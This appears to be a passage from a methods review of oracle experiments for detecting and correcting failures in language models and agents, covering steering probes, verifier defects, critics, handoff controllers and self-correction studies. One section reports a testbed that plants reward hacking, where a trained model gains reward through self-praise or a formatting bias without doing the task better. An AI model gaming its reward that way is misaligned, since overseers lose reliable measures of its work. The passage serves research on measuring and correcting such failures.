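*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used this control on a method for shortening a model's reasoning. Reasoning models often recheck work that is already right. The method discourages this by adding a fixed direction to the model's activations at paragraph breaks. On a set of school-level maths problems, this cut tokens (the word fragments a model writes) by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, possibly because the method also suppressed checks that would have caught mistakes.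 Vitenko therefore trained a probe to predict, at each break, whether a useful check was about to start. When the probe predicted one, the method did not add the direction at that break or the next three.

The probe had a respectable AUROC of 0.84, but only about 0.5% of breaks come just before a useful check. At the chosen threshold, the probe fired at 10% of breaks and caught 36.6% of the useful ones, which implies that only about 2% of its firings were correct.

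In the control arm, the pauses in steering started at random breaks, again in blocks of four. Vitenko tuned their frequency on 50 training questions so that both arms would leave about the same share of breaks unsteered. The shares were 27.8% with the probe and 28.2% with random pauses. On 400 hard maths questions, accuracy was 86.75% with the probe and 87.75% with random pauses, a difference that could be due to chance because its 95% interval (−2.69 to +0.62 points) includes zero. The probe saved 20.1% of tokens, against 29.5% with random pauses. It preserved twice as many useful checks per answer, but also 2.6 times as many pointless ones, because each firing let a run of doubts continue.

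Without the random arm, the probe might have seemed to work, because weakening the steering can reduce the accuracy loss wherever it is done. On another set of 400 questions, halving the steering strength everywhere reduced the loss from 3.12 to 1.62 points. Comparing the probe only with full steering would have mixed this effect with any benefit from where the probe placed the breaks.

A perfect probe might still help despite this result. Testing this would require an oracle arm, which is hard to build here because steering changes what the model writes next, so labels from unsteered runs may no longer apply.

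Two details of this design are worth copying. The random pauses matched the probe's in number and length, so the arms differed only in where the pauses began. Vitenko also ran a placebo intervention that added random directions at the same strength as the real intervention. With the placebo, answers stayed the same length or grew longer, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain why the real intervention shortened them.

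### What the oracle reveals

An oracle can reveal that something is wrong, where the fault is, when to act, or what the right answer is, and each of these helps more than the one before. Suppose a travel agent program books a flight for the wrong date at step 12 of 30. The weakest oracle indicates only that the run will fail. A stronger one also locates the fault at step 12. A still stronger one flags the fault as it happens, before the program pays, and the strongest supplies the correct date.

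Experimenters often provide more than an error flag. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) includes a baseline in which a simulator checks a model's route plan. If a move is impossible, the feedback identifies the faulty step and its position, and states that the move would hit a wall or leave the map. The paper treats the result as an upper bound for prompting methods with perfect self-verification. The result does not show the best performance possible with a verifier that only accepts or rejects plans, because the model would then have to find the faulty step itself.

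The location of an error can matter a great deal. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) studies a method in which a model finds the first error in its reasoning, cuts the text there and rewrites the rest. If the cut comes too late, the error stays in the text and the new attempt fails. The study's "oracle" location is the consensus of three language models, or the earliest error any of them names if they disagree, so it is a strong estimate rather than ground truth.

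An experiment can force the detector's verdict to test how well a method locates an error, separately from how well it detects one. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) does this in conversations where a model tries to identify a hidden target, such as an animal, and has to recover from earlier mistakes. Every method uses the same controller, which always chooses to verify, so the methods differ only in which earlier step they pick for repair. The average recovery cost was 12.5 for the paper's own method and 21.2 when Llama 3.1 8B picked the step.

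An arm in which the oracle supplies the right answer doesn't test whether the model can repair a mistake after a flag, but it can still be a useful addition. Zhang and colleagues replaced a weak intervention, in which the model rechecks its own answer, with one that supplies the correct answer. The gain from a better controller rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on maths problems but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on a question-answering benchmark. The weak intervention had probably limited that gain, at least on the maths problems.

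Answers can also leak by accident, as Zhu and Chang found in their own experiment (*A Verifier Can Leak the Answer*, 2026). They planted faults in a simulated agent that makes decisions under changing demand and stock levels, and a diagnostic program had to identify the faulty components from summary data. They compared an exact search for the best-scoring explanation with a quick, approximate one, expecting the exact search to do better. Both searches chose the same components in all 12 cases and found the planted fault in nine.

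An audit explained the tie. In all nine cases, some of the program's rules explicitly named the planted components. With those rules removed, the program still recovered the fault in eight of the nine cases, because a test that disturbed one component at a time also revealed the answer. Once the program had made its routine deductions, neither search had a real choice left in any of the nine cases.

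The wording of a warning can also leak ground-truth information in an oracle ablation. If an experimenter who knows that the date is wrong writes "check the date", the arm no longer tests a bare flag. Using one fixed message for every flag prevents this. The always-flag arm can then send the same message to good cases, so the break rate is measured for the same intervention.

### Where the true labels come from

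#### Planted misbehaviour

An experimenter who causes the misbehaviour should know when it starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this principle to build CHERRL, a testbed for reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. They trained a small language model on scores from a judge, also a language model, and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They recorded the first judge's score and the bonus separately, so they could see when the total kept rising while the first judge's score stalled or fell.

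Even here, the start of the misbehaviour depends partly on how it is defined. Wang and colleagues date it to the first training step at which two measures pass set thresholds: the gap between the total and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that contain the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. For self-praise on one dataset, all 12 results fell between steps 478 and 492, but for a formatting bias, they ranged from 301 to 443. An oracle that intervenes at step 301 could therefore be 142 steps early under another reasonable pair of thresholds.

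Two of the eight settings never produced reward hacking, so a planted incentive doesn't guarantee bad cases to test on. The clean score is only a reference point, because the judge that gives it may itself be biased. Planted misbehaviour may also be easier to spot or correct than misbehaviour that arises unprompted.

#### Hidden tests and success checkers

A benchmark's success checker, the code that scores each run, can accept failures and reject successes. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three robot benchmarks in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, and confirmed 61 defects in 49 of the tasks. Forty of the defects made a checker accept work that didn't meet the instruction, such as lifting a bottle that the robot should have shaken. The other 21 made it reject valid work, such as picking up two bottles as instructed but not holding them over the centre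 of the table. The original and repaired checkers disagreed on up to 9.1% of a robot policy's runs. Testing a checker on expert demonstrations misses these defects, because experts don't stop halfway or finish in unexpected ways.

An oracle detector that copies such a checker makes both kinds of error, and the balance between them differs by benchmark. In RoboCasa365, Song and colleagues found 17 defects that let bad work pass and one that rejects good work. In RoboDojo, they found three that let bad work pass and nine that reject good work. An oracle built on RoboCasa365's checkers would therefore err mostly by missing failures, while one built on RoboDojo's would err more often by interrupting successes.

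Some checkers confirm that the agent made the requested change but not that it left everything else alone. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, hand-edited correct runs from two benchmarks for software agents. The checkers caught every edit that left a task incomplete or wrong. But AppWorld's checkers passed a run that sent a colleague the same payment request twice and another that queued a song twice. When WorkArena's checker ran once after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in an extra form field. The edits were deliberate, so these counts don't show how often such errors occur in practice.

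This loophole is a problem for oracle ablations because a common intervention is to make the agent retry, and a retry can repeat a payment that has already gone through. The checker would count the run as a success, so the measured break rate would be too low. Abrich fixed this in AppWorld by adding a check on the number of new records, which rejected all six duplicates and none of the six correct runs.

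#### Reference answers

Maths and quiz questions often come with reference answers, so labelling takes little work. Differences in notation can still cause errors. Before grading, Vitenko had to rewrite eight of the 500 reference answers in one test set because they used a shorthand for fractions. A reference value may also be wrong, as with the band gaps described earlier, and a right final answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was sound.

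Reference answers can also label steps in the middle of a run. To decide whether a check was useful, Vitenko stopped the model just before and just after the check, forced an answer each time, and counted the check as useful if a wrong answer became right. Of 43,539 checks, 1.8% were useful by this measure. The label is approximate because the model might have corrected itself later without the check, and a check that doesn't change the answer immediately may prevent a later mistake.

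#### Human labels

When no test or answer exists, people can label the runs, but they may disagree. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, had three annotators mark where someone should have interrupted an agent as it fixed a bug in an astronomy library. All three labeled the same 56 actions using the same written instructions, and they could ask for a pause, a reflection on other approaches or a clarification. One annotator initially asked for clarification at 53 of the 56 actions, so Modgil discarded those labels and had the annotator start again after a clearer briefing.

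The final labels marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was on all three lists, and the lists of six and 15 had nothing in common. Modgil measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For whether to interrupt at all, alpha was 1 − 0.2738/0.2874, or 0.047. It was 0.226 for reflection and −0.106 for clarification, and was uninformative for pauses because one annotator never asked for one. By a common standard, labels are reliable only if alpha is at least 0.667. A later correction to the paper, about an automatic frustration monitor, does not change these figures.

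In this run, there was no single true label for an oracle to return. An oracle based on one annotator would have intervened at entirely different moments from an oracle based on another. One run and three annotators are too few to measure how much people disagree in general. When annotators' labels differ like this, an experimenter can run a separate oracle arm for each annotator and report the spread of results, or replace the question of when to intervene with one that an experiment can answer.

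#### Replaying a run from the same point

Replay shows what would have happened if someone had intervened. The experimenter rebuilds the state of a recorded run at a chosen point, lets the agent continue, then returns to the same point and applies the intervention. Comparing the outcomes shows whether the intervention helped, which is the information a benefit oracle needs. Zhang and colleagues call this prefix branching and keep a replay only if it matches the original run step by step.

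Replaying each action once gives only one sample. When Zhang and colleagues repeated both actions five times, the best action changed at three of 72 points in household tasks and six of 72 in science tasks, mostly where the options were nearly equal. Replay also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, and some actions, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone. Running both branches took about twice as long as running one.

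In these replays, an agent that continued after the branch ran to the end of the task without further intervention, whereas a deployed controller could still intervene a few steps later. The measured value of continuing may therefore be too low.

### Planning and analysing the runs

Before the first run, the team should write down what counts as a bad case, how it will measure harm and usefulness, how many runs it will do and which results would end the test early. Vitenko set a tolerance of 2 percentage points in advance and accepted a method only if the lower end of the 95% interval for its accuracy change stayed above −2 points. A preset rule also ended work on one steering direction that failed in development, before it was tried on the hard test sets.

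Experimenters will still make some decisions after seeing the results. Abrich lists three, including a comparison added after the first verdicts. Modgil declined to rescore the automatic triggers against the actions two annotators had marked, because those actions had been picked out after the triggers' outputs were known.

Every arm should use the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds at 240 of 400 tasks alone and 260 with the intervention, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the two arms used different sets of 400 tasks, the 95% interval would run from about −1.7 to 11.7 points and would include zero. If they used the same tasks, and the intervention rescued 40 runs and broke 20, the standard error would be:

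√(40 + 20 − (40 − 20)²/400) / 400 ≈ 0.019

The interval would then run from about 1.2 to 8.8 points. Data points from the same run are not independent, so the interval should be calculated with the run or the task as the unit.

Each task also needs several runs with different seeds, the numbers that set an agent's random choices. Training experiments need to repeat the whole training run. Vitenko trained each student model only once and notes that many test samples don't make up for this.

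Rare harms need particular care because a small test can show no failures even when the failure rate is high. If n independent cases produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Zhu and Chang saw no false detections among 20 components in a later test, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false detection rate. A limit below 1% would require 299 cases without a failure.

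### Choosing the next step

In the table below, an arm succeeds if it reduces harm by the amount set in advance and keeps the loss of usefulness within the tolerance. When the oracle arm fails, the intervention is the most likely cause, but the flags may have come too late for it to work, or the experiment may have used a label oracle where it needed a benefit oracle. Replaying some runs from earlier points can test both of these other explanations.

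Two arms match only if the whole interval for their difference lies within the tolerance. A wide interval that includes zero means the experiment was too small to tell them apart.

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| The oracle fails | Check the timing of the flags and the definition of the labels. If both are sound, change the intervention. |
| The oracle succeeds and the learned detector fails | Keep the intervention and work on detection. |
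| Both succeed | Test the pipeline under realistic conditions, including cases unlike those used to build the detector. |
| "Always flag" matches the oracle | A detector may be unnecessary. Compare the cost of intervening every time with the cost of building and running one. |

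## Experiments on running agents

When a language model carries out a task in many steps, an intervention can come before the task fails, but it can also derail a run that was going well. Vasudev and colleagues tested this with a learned critic and then with a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues instead made the intervention close to perfect. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tried several interventions on the same failures.

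### An accurate critic that made agents worse

Vasudev and colleagues, at the AI company Writer, used three models as agents: Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. The tasks came from HotPotQA (questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (assistant tasks that need web searches and other tools) and ALFWorld (household chores in a text-only simulator). While the agent worked, a critic with 0.6 billion parameters predicted whether the run would fail. This was the critic with the AUROC of 0.94, and a 14-billion-parameter critic did no better.

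When the risk passed a threshold, the system either rolled back the step and had the agent try again, or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The researchers ran both interventions with the critic's raw scores and with calibrated scores, rescaled to fit observed failure rates.

On HotPotQA, Qwen answered 57.0% of questions correctly by itself, 54.7% with calibrated rollback and 49.7% with calibrated warnings. GLM scored 70.3%, 68.7% and 66.7% in the same three conditions. MiniMax started at 64.0% and lost about 26 points. It lost more on GAIA, falling from 46.7% to between 12.2% and 16.7% depending on the variant. Qwen and GLM also scored lower in every GAIA variant, but by less than 12 points, the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect with 90 runs per arm.

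Much of MiniMax's collapse came from runs that ended without an answer. On HotPotQA, the share of such runs rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A Qwen run shows how this happens. Asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent immediately had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic flagged that step, so the agent ran a search, and the critic flagged the search too. The agent used all 18 of its steps without submitting an answer.

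Calibration cut the critic's interventions on GLM from 2.50 per task to 0.73, but on MiniMax only from 2.78 to 2.71. GLM's small losses may therefore partly reflect how rarely the critic interrupted it.

Vasudev and colleagues replaced the critic's flags with random ones to separate the effect of its choices from the effect of interrupting at all. They used Qwen on HotPotQA, with rollback as the intervention. The agent succeeded 57% of the time without intervention, 48.3% with random flags on 20% of steps, and 41.7% with random flags on 50% of steps. Random flags at the critic's own rate gave 49.0%, compared with 51.0% for the critic at its usual threshold and 54.0% at its best one. The critic's choice of steps therefore added between 2 and 5 points, and 5 points is about the smallest difference that 300 runs can detect. A stricter threshold should cause fewer interventions and bring success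 closer to 57%, but the strictest one tested gave 48%, which suggests that chance affected these results considerably.

The paper traces every regression to the first two steps, where the agent would otherwise have succeeded at once, and advises against intervening that early. But a rule that allowed rollback only after step 5 still scored 53.0%, a 4-point shortfall. Either later interventions also do some harm, or the shortfall is noise.

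### The oracle ceiling on HotPotQA

Vasudev and colleagues then asked what calibrated rollback would achieve if it predicted failures perfectly and acted only on episodes that fail without it. They also calculated the success rate from always picking the better of two completed runs. In the table, the share of failures rescued is each gain divided by the agent's baseline failure rate.

| Agent | Alone | Oracle rollback | Failures rescued | Better of two runs | Failures rescued |
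|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% (+7.7) | 18% | 68.0% (+11.0) | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% (+4.7) | 16% | 77.0% (+6.7) | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% (+4.0) | 11% | 75.0% (+11.0) | 31% |

The paper's text is inconsistent about these gains. It gives the oracle's gain as 3 to 8 points in one place and 4 to 8 in another, and the gain from picking the better run as 11 to 17. The table's figures are the ones to use because they match the baselines.

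With a perfect choice of episodes, rollback rescued between about a ninth and a sixth of the failures. How far this result limits other detectors depends on how the researchers obtained it. They may have rerun the agents with an oracle, or taken the existing pairs of runs, with and without the critic, and counted every task that succeeded in at least one. The paper's description fits either reading, but its other numbers fit the second better. It reports that MiniMax had 7.3 disruptions for every recovery. If recoveries added 4.0 points, disruptions subtracted about 29, for a net loss of 25, close to the measured loss of 26.

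On that reading, the oracle selected only the episodes. The learned critic still determined whether and at which step to intervene in a failing run. Failures that the critic missed, or flagged too early or too late, count as failures that rollback couldn't fix. The ceiling therefore applies to rollback with this critic's timing. Rollback might fix more failures with a detector that caught the first bad step, but nobody has measured that.

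Luck shifts the ceiling the other way, because some failing tasks would have succeeded on a second attempt without the intervention. The last two columns of the table indicate roughly how many, provided that they come from two independent baseline runs. They probably do, because pairing a baseline run with an intervention run would reproduce the oracle figure, and the paper's related analysis of selection compares runs with different seeds. If so, retrying rescued more failures than intervening did for all three agents. The difference is large for MiniMax (33 of 300 runs against 12) but could be chance for Qwen (33 against 23) and GLM (20 against 14).

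The same comparison suggests that some of the disruption may be due to chance. Calibrated rollback lowered Qwen's success rate by 2.3 points overall while recovering 7.7, so it must have disrupted about 10 points' worth of successes. Two runs of Qwen without intervention would differ by 11 points in each direction. For GLM, the disruption was 6.3 points, and 6.7 would be expected from chance. Ordinary variation between runs could therefore account for all the disruption in these two models, but MiniMax's 29 points are far more than the 11 expected from chance. However, the paper matched each intervention run to a baseline run with the same starting conditions, and a shared seed would reduce the variation between runs. Rerunning the agents with that pairing and no critic would have shown how much of the disruption was due to chance.

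The gap between the two ceilings is 2.0 to 7.0 points in Vasudev and colleagues' table, though they put it at 6 to 11. It arises because rollback rescues fewer failures than a fresh attempt does. They call the gap a "disruption tax", but disruption can't be the cause, since the oracle never intervenes in a run that would have succeeded.

Running the agent twice and selecting the better run is reasonable where two runs are feasible, but choosing between them is also a detection problem and needs an oracle. When only one of the two runs had succeeded, the critic chose correctly on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

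### A pilot that predicted a gain on ALFWorld

ALFWorld was the only benchmark where intervening seemed to help. Qwen completed 5.8% of the chores by itself and 8.6% with warnings based on the critic's raw scores (p = 0.014). Vasudev and colleagues tested several variants, and the p-values in their tables are uncorrected. If this one is too, adjusting for four comparisons would raise it to 0.056. They treat the gain as a sign of the effect's direction, not as a precise estimate of its size.

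A small pilot had predicted that intervening would help. Its failure rate was 0.89, its recovery rate 0.12 and its disruption rate 0.56, which put the break-even failure rate at 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. Since 89% is higher, the rule said to go ahead. The same rates also predict the size of the gain:

0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 0.045

This is 4.5 points, more than any variant achieved. Calibrated rollback, the mechanism the researchers used for their pilots, gained 1.1 points with Qwen and 0.3 with GLM.

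The pilot's recovery and disruption rates may mostly be due to chance, since rerunning tasks without the intervention also produces recoveries and disruptions. If every task had the same 11% chance of success, the recovery rate from such a rerun would be 0.11, almost the same as the pilot's 0.12. The disruption rate is also based on very little data. If each of 50 pilot tasks ran once, only five or six succeeded at baseline and could be disrupted.

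The paper's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA also don't give a usable threshold. They list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, which would be a clear net gain, but GLM's success rate didn't rise in either benchmark, so the counts aren't pairs of task outcomes. A team that wants to copy the pilot should compare success rates with and without the intervention, include a plain rerun, and use far more than 50 tasks if successes are rare.

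### A strong intervention and a weak signal

Zhang and colleagues used a strong intervention from the start. In their main experiments on ALFWorld, they intervened by handing the task to the simulator's built-in expert planner, which worked until it finished or reached the 20-step limit. The planner could still fail, for example after the agent had done something irreversible, but it was much more capable than the agents, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

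The researchers replayed runs from the same point to find out what continuing, handing over and quitting would each have led to. They scored a controller by its regret, the average difference between the value of the best of these actions and the value of the one it chose. A controller that learned from the outcomes of all three actions, using simple features such as the step number and the type of command, had a regret of 0.110, compared with 0.506 for a rule based on a failure score.

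Even when the researchers used the test outcomes to choose the thresholds and the order of actions, which no deployed system could do, the failure score still left a regret of 0.275. This was because the score was high both when handing over was best and when quitting was best. Among cases with a score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%.

The two controllers differed in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a matched comparison that changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the same 26 features, kind of model and method for setting thresholds. They repeated it on a second set of runs, with decision points spread across each run. Lower numbers in the table are better.

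| What the model learned to predict | Regret, main runs | Regret, points across the run |
|---|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Value of the handoff minus value of continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of the handoff | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Value of continuing and value of the handoff, as two numbers | 0.069 | 0.095 |

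Learning more about the value of continuing barely improves the decision, while learning anything about the value of the handoff removes at least 70% of the regret in the main runs. The difference between the two values works less well than the handoff's value alone because a small difference could mean that both options are good or that both are hopeless, so it can't be used to decide when to quit.

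On ALFWorld with an expert planner, the signal was the weak part because of what it measured. Even a perfect failure predictor would have had the same problem, since it is only a label oracle. On the second set of runs, handing over at every decision point had a regret of 0.263, slightly lower than the deployed failure rule's 0.286.

The result depends on the intervention being capable. When the planner issued a random wrong command at 10% to 40% of its steps, learning about the handoff still beat learning about failure. When the planner stopped after two or three steps, every handoff-based signal that used a single number did worse than the failure score, and only the pair of values did better. These comparisons are noisy because each variant had only six runs.

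### An intervention that always succeeds

On two question-answering benchmarks, the intervention only had the same model answer again, with a calculation tool for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, or a search for HotPotQA. When the intervention supplied the correct answer instead, the gain from a better controller rose from 0.028 to 0.127 on GSM8K, but only from 0.043 to 0.052 on HotPotQA.

Zhang and colleagues made this change in their recorded data and retrained both controllers. They took the result to suggest that weak second answers had limited the better controller on GSM8K, while on HotPotQA the failure score already provided most of the benefit.

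They rightly describe the probe as a diagnostic, because it changes the training data along with the intervention and so can't prove either explanation. The probe also changes the decision problem. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth −0.5, and intervening subtracts 0.1, so an intervention that always succeeds is worth 0.9. If continuing fails with probability p, it is worth 1 − 1.5p on average. Intervening is therefore better than continuing whenever p is above 1/15, and quitting is never the best choice. Since the best action now depends only on the failure probability, the 0.127 measures how much better one controller estimated and used that probability than the other. It doesn't measure the value of information missing from the failure score.

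The probe's figures also allow a rougher comparison of the whole pipeline. With the weak intervention, the failure-based rule had a regret of 0.414 on GSM8K. No action is worth more than 1, so the rule earned at most 0.586 per question. With correct answers, its regret was 0.144 and the best action was always worth at least 0.9, so it earned at least 0.756. On HotPotQA, the same reasoning gives at most 0.546 with the weak intervention and at least 0.828 with correct answers. An ideal intervention would therefore have helped greatly on both benchmarks, even though it increased the benefit of a better controller on only one. The intervention isn't the only bottleneck, because perfect hindsight about when to use the weak one would also have gained up to 0.414 on GSM8K, though part of that gain would be luck.

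### A real handoff

In the online test by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the agents worked on 300 new ALFWorld tasks and could hand them over to GPT-5.4 rather than to the planner. With the failure-based rule, they handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks were completed. With the controller trained on handoff outcomes, they handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks were completed. Handing over every task led to 40% completion, so some tasks went better when the smaller agent kept them.

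Better decisions therefore still helped with a practical intervention, but the handoff also limited how many tasks could be completed. The agents completed 24% of the tasks alone, and GPT-5.4 completed 40% when they always handed over. Even if those two sets of tasks didn't overlap, a controller that chose perfectly between never and always handing over for each task would complete only 64%. A later handoff might add a few more, but the intervention could not have rescued much of the rest.

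Under the scoring scheme described earlier, the best controller averaged 0.020, and quitting every task at the first decision would have scored −0.010. The difference of 0.030, with no confidence interval, is weak evidence that the system was worth running under that scoring. It is also unclear how much of the controller's advantage came from better handoffs and how much from better timing in stopping.

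### Matching the intervention to the failure

These experiments apply a single intervention to every kind of failure. Jin and colleagues asked whether different failures need different interventions. They ran four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol) on nine benchmarks, for nearly 900,000 runs. They changed one thing at a time between runs: the model, its time and token budget, any written instructions added to the prompt (a "skill"), or the harness, which is the software around the model. The plainer harness gives the model a standard answer format or tool interface, and a richer one also returns error messages and allows up to three retries.

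The researchers labelled why each failed run failed before looking at what any other setup did with it. They then assigned a remedy to each type of failure: a skill for procedural mistakes, a richer harness for execution errors, and a stronger model for missing knowledge or faulty reasoning. Finally, they compared the matched remedy with the average of the others.

A richer harness beat the other remedies by 9.6 percentage points on execution errors, and a stronger model beat the others by 64.5 points on failures of knowledge or reasoning. Skills had no clear advantage on procedural mistakes (3.8 points, 95% interval −5.7 to 14.5). A stronger model rescued the most failures of every type, but it replaces the agent rather than repairing it. Among remedies that kept the model, the richer harness rescued 33.5% of execution failures, compared with 18.4% for the next best.

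Matching helps, but in 59.7% of the comparisons no single remedy that Jin and colleagues tried led to success. Even a perfect detector that also identified the type of failure could not have saved those runs with the interventions available. The labels cover only 56.5% of the failures, so the share could differ for the rest.

A retry worked best when the failure had produced a visible error. On SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, the richer harness rescued 76.9% of Qwen's failures with a visible error and 1.3% of those without one. Nearly all of these rescues fixed the answer's format, not its content. On spreadsheet tasks the difference was small, 21.5% versus 17.4%. In a set of programming tasks, the model saw an error in at least 70% of runs but repaired at most 2% of them, because the test results didn't indicate what to change.

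Across the seven benchmarks with pass-or-fail scores, the richer harness rescued 8.5% of failing runs and broke 5.9% of successful ones. By the threshold formula, the harness gives a net benefit if an agent fails more than about 41% of the time. These agents failed 53% of the time, and the net gain was 1.8 points. Jin and colleagues didn't compare individual changes with the variation between identical runs, so some rescues and breakages are probably due to chance. They also didn't separate the effect of the error message from that of the retry.

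One of their smaller experiments shows the difference between detecting a gap in a model's knowledge and filling it. On 300 obscure factual questions, Qwen answered 5.0% correctly and 263 wrongly. The researchers then told it to answer only from facts it recalled and otherwise to request a search. Wrong answers fell to 45, but correct ones also fell, to 2.0%. When the system answered each request with passages from the pages the benchmark cites, accuracy rose to 60.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the information supplied. Accuracy reached 72.0% when the system supplied passages with every question, so relying on the model to notice its own gaps lowered accuracy by 12 points.

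Jin and colleagues also built an oracle that picks the best setup for each task. To keep luck from inflating the result, they picked each setup using one run and scored it on the others. The oracle reached 49.2%, compared with 45.3% for one good setup used for every task. The learned selectors they tried did worse than the fixed setup. Perfect selection added about 4 points, no more than a modest improvement in the remedies themselves would add.

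### How often the intervention was the limiting part

Results on ALFWorld depend on the intervention. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiments, Qwen failed 94% of the chores, so nearly every flag would have been right even from a detector that flagged everything, and false alarms could lower the success rate by at most 5.8 points. The agent's success rate stayed below 9% because neither a warning nor a retry gave it an ability it lacked. Zhang and colleagues saw the same in a small trial in which the agent itself replanned or reconsidered. Doing so did better than continuing in at most one of eight attempts, and every controller learned to quit instead. When an expert planner was available, the choice of when to call it limited performance.

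On HotPotQA, the evidence against rollback is strong for MiniMax, because a plain rerun rescued almost three times as many failures as rollback did. For Qwen and GLM, the results show only that rollback helped little when the critic chose when to use it. Nobody ran an oracle on GAIA, so MiniMax's large losses there could have come from bad flags, a harmful intervention or both.

Most of the agents in the intervention tests were small, and the interventions were generic. In the study with newer models, Jin and colleagues used only the weakest, Qwen3.5-9B, to test how much a visible error mattered. A stronger agent might use warnings better, or it might have fewer failures that a warning could fix.

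All of these experiments also measure task success, so their results apply to interventions that have to get the agent back to a correct result. A low recovery rate is no argument against an intervention that only needs to stop an agent from deleting files or sending a payment. Where recovery is needed, an intervention can still repair most of the errors it catches. The chemistry checker did so, and was limited by how many it detected.

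## Experiments on correcting answers

When questions have known answers, an experimenter can build an oracle detector by checking the model's answers against them. In 2023, papers on two methods, RCI and Reflexion, reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing and revising it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the gains depended on such an oracle.

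### Self-correction with true labels

Huang and colleagues had a model answer a question, review its answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In the oracle version, they compared each answer with the true one and stopped as soon as it was correct. In the other version, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

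| Model and test | First answer | Revised with true labels | Revised without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotPotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

The labels raise accuracy even if the model's reviews are worthless. With them, the model never revises a right answer, so accuracy can't fall, and every lucky second guess counts as a correction. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. A program that replaced each wrong answer with a random guess among the options not yet tried, and guessed once more if that was wrong too, would fix half the errors. This would take GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table. For GPT-4, random guessing would have reached 91.0%,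 above the 85.5% it achieved by reviewing its answers.

Without labels, the model has to detect its own errors, and it can change right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When a change affected correctness, it more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. Rewording the review instruction didn't help. With three other wordings, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to between 90% and 91% after two rounds, and Llama-2's fell from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

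The results with labels are still useful as an upper bound, but it was a mistake to present them as something a model could do alone. They should also be compared with a method that uses a similar number of model calls, because two rounds of revision take up to five. Huang and colleagues had an earlier version of GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K question six times and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy from 76.7% to 85.3%, about as high as the later version reached with true labels.

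### Self-correction in newer models

Newer models still gain little from reviewing their answers without new information. Polat and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B as a control for their chemistry checker. They asked the models for molecular formulas, space groups (which describe a crystal's symmetry) and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements).

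When models reviewed their answers without tools, the error rate for formulas and space groups changed by at most one percentage point. For formation energies, it rose from 31% to 38%, as the models spoiled 55 right answers and fixed 35 wrong ones. Some of that rise may come from formatting, because the grader misread one kind of minus sign and the models used it more in some conditions than in others. Having the model write and answer its own checking questions before revising lowered the formula error only from 21.7% to 18.8%. The test questions mostly require memory rather than reasoning, so these experiments don't fully retest the 2023 claim.

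An agent that can run its own code gets new information from the error messages. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), ten agents worked on command-line tasks. Language-model judges found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official checker on it.

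The agents' own checks exposed 61% of the wrong first solutions, and the agents repaired 49% of the errors they found. When a check reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time. The success rate rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points from the first complete solution to the final one. Current agents can therefore correct themselves when they get external feedback.

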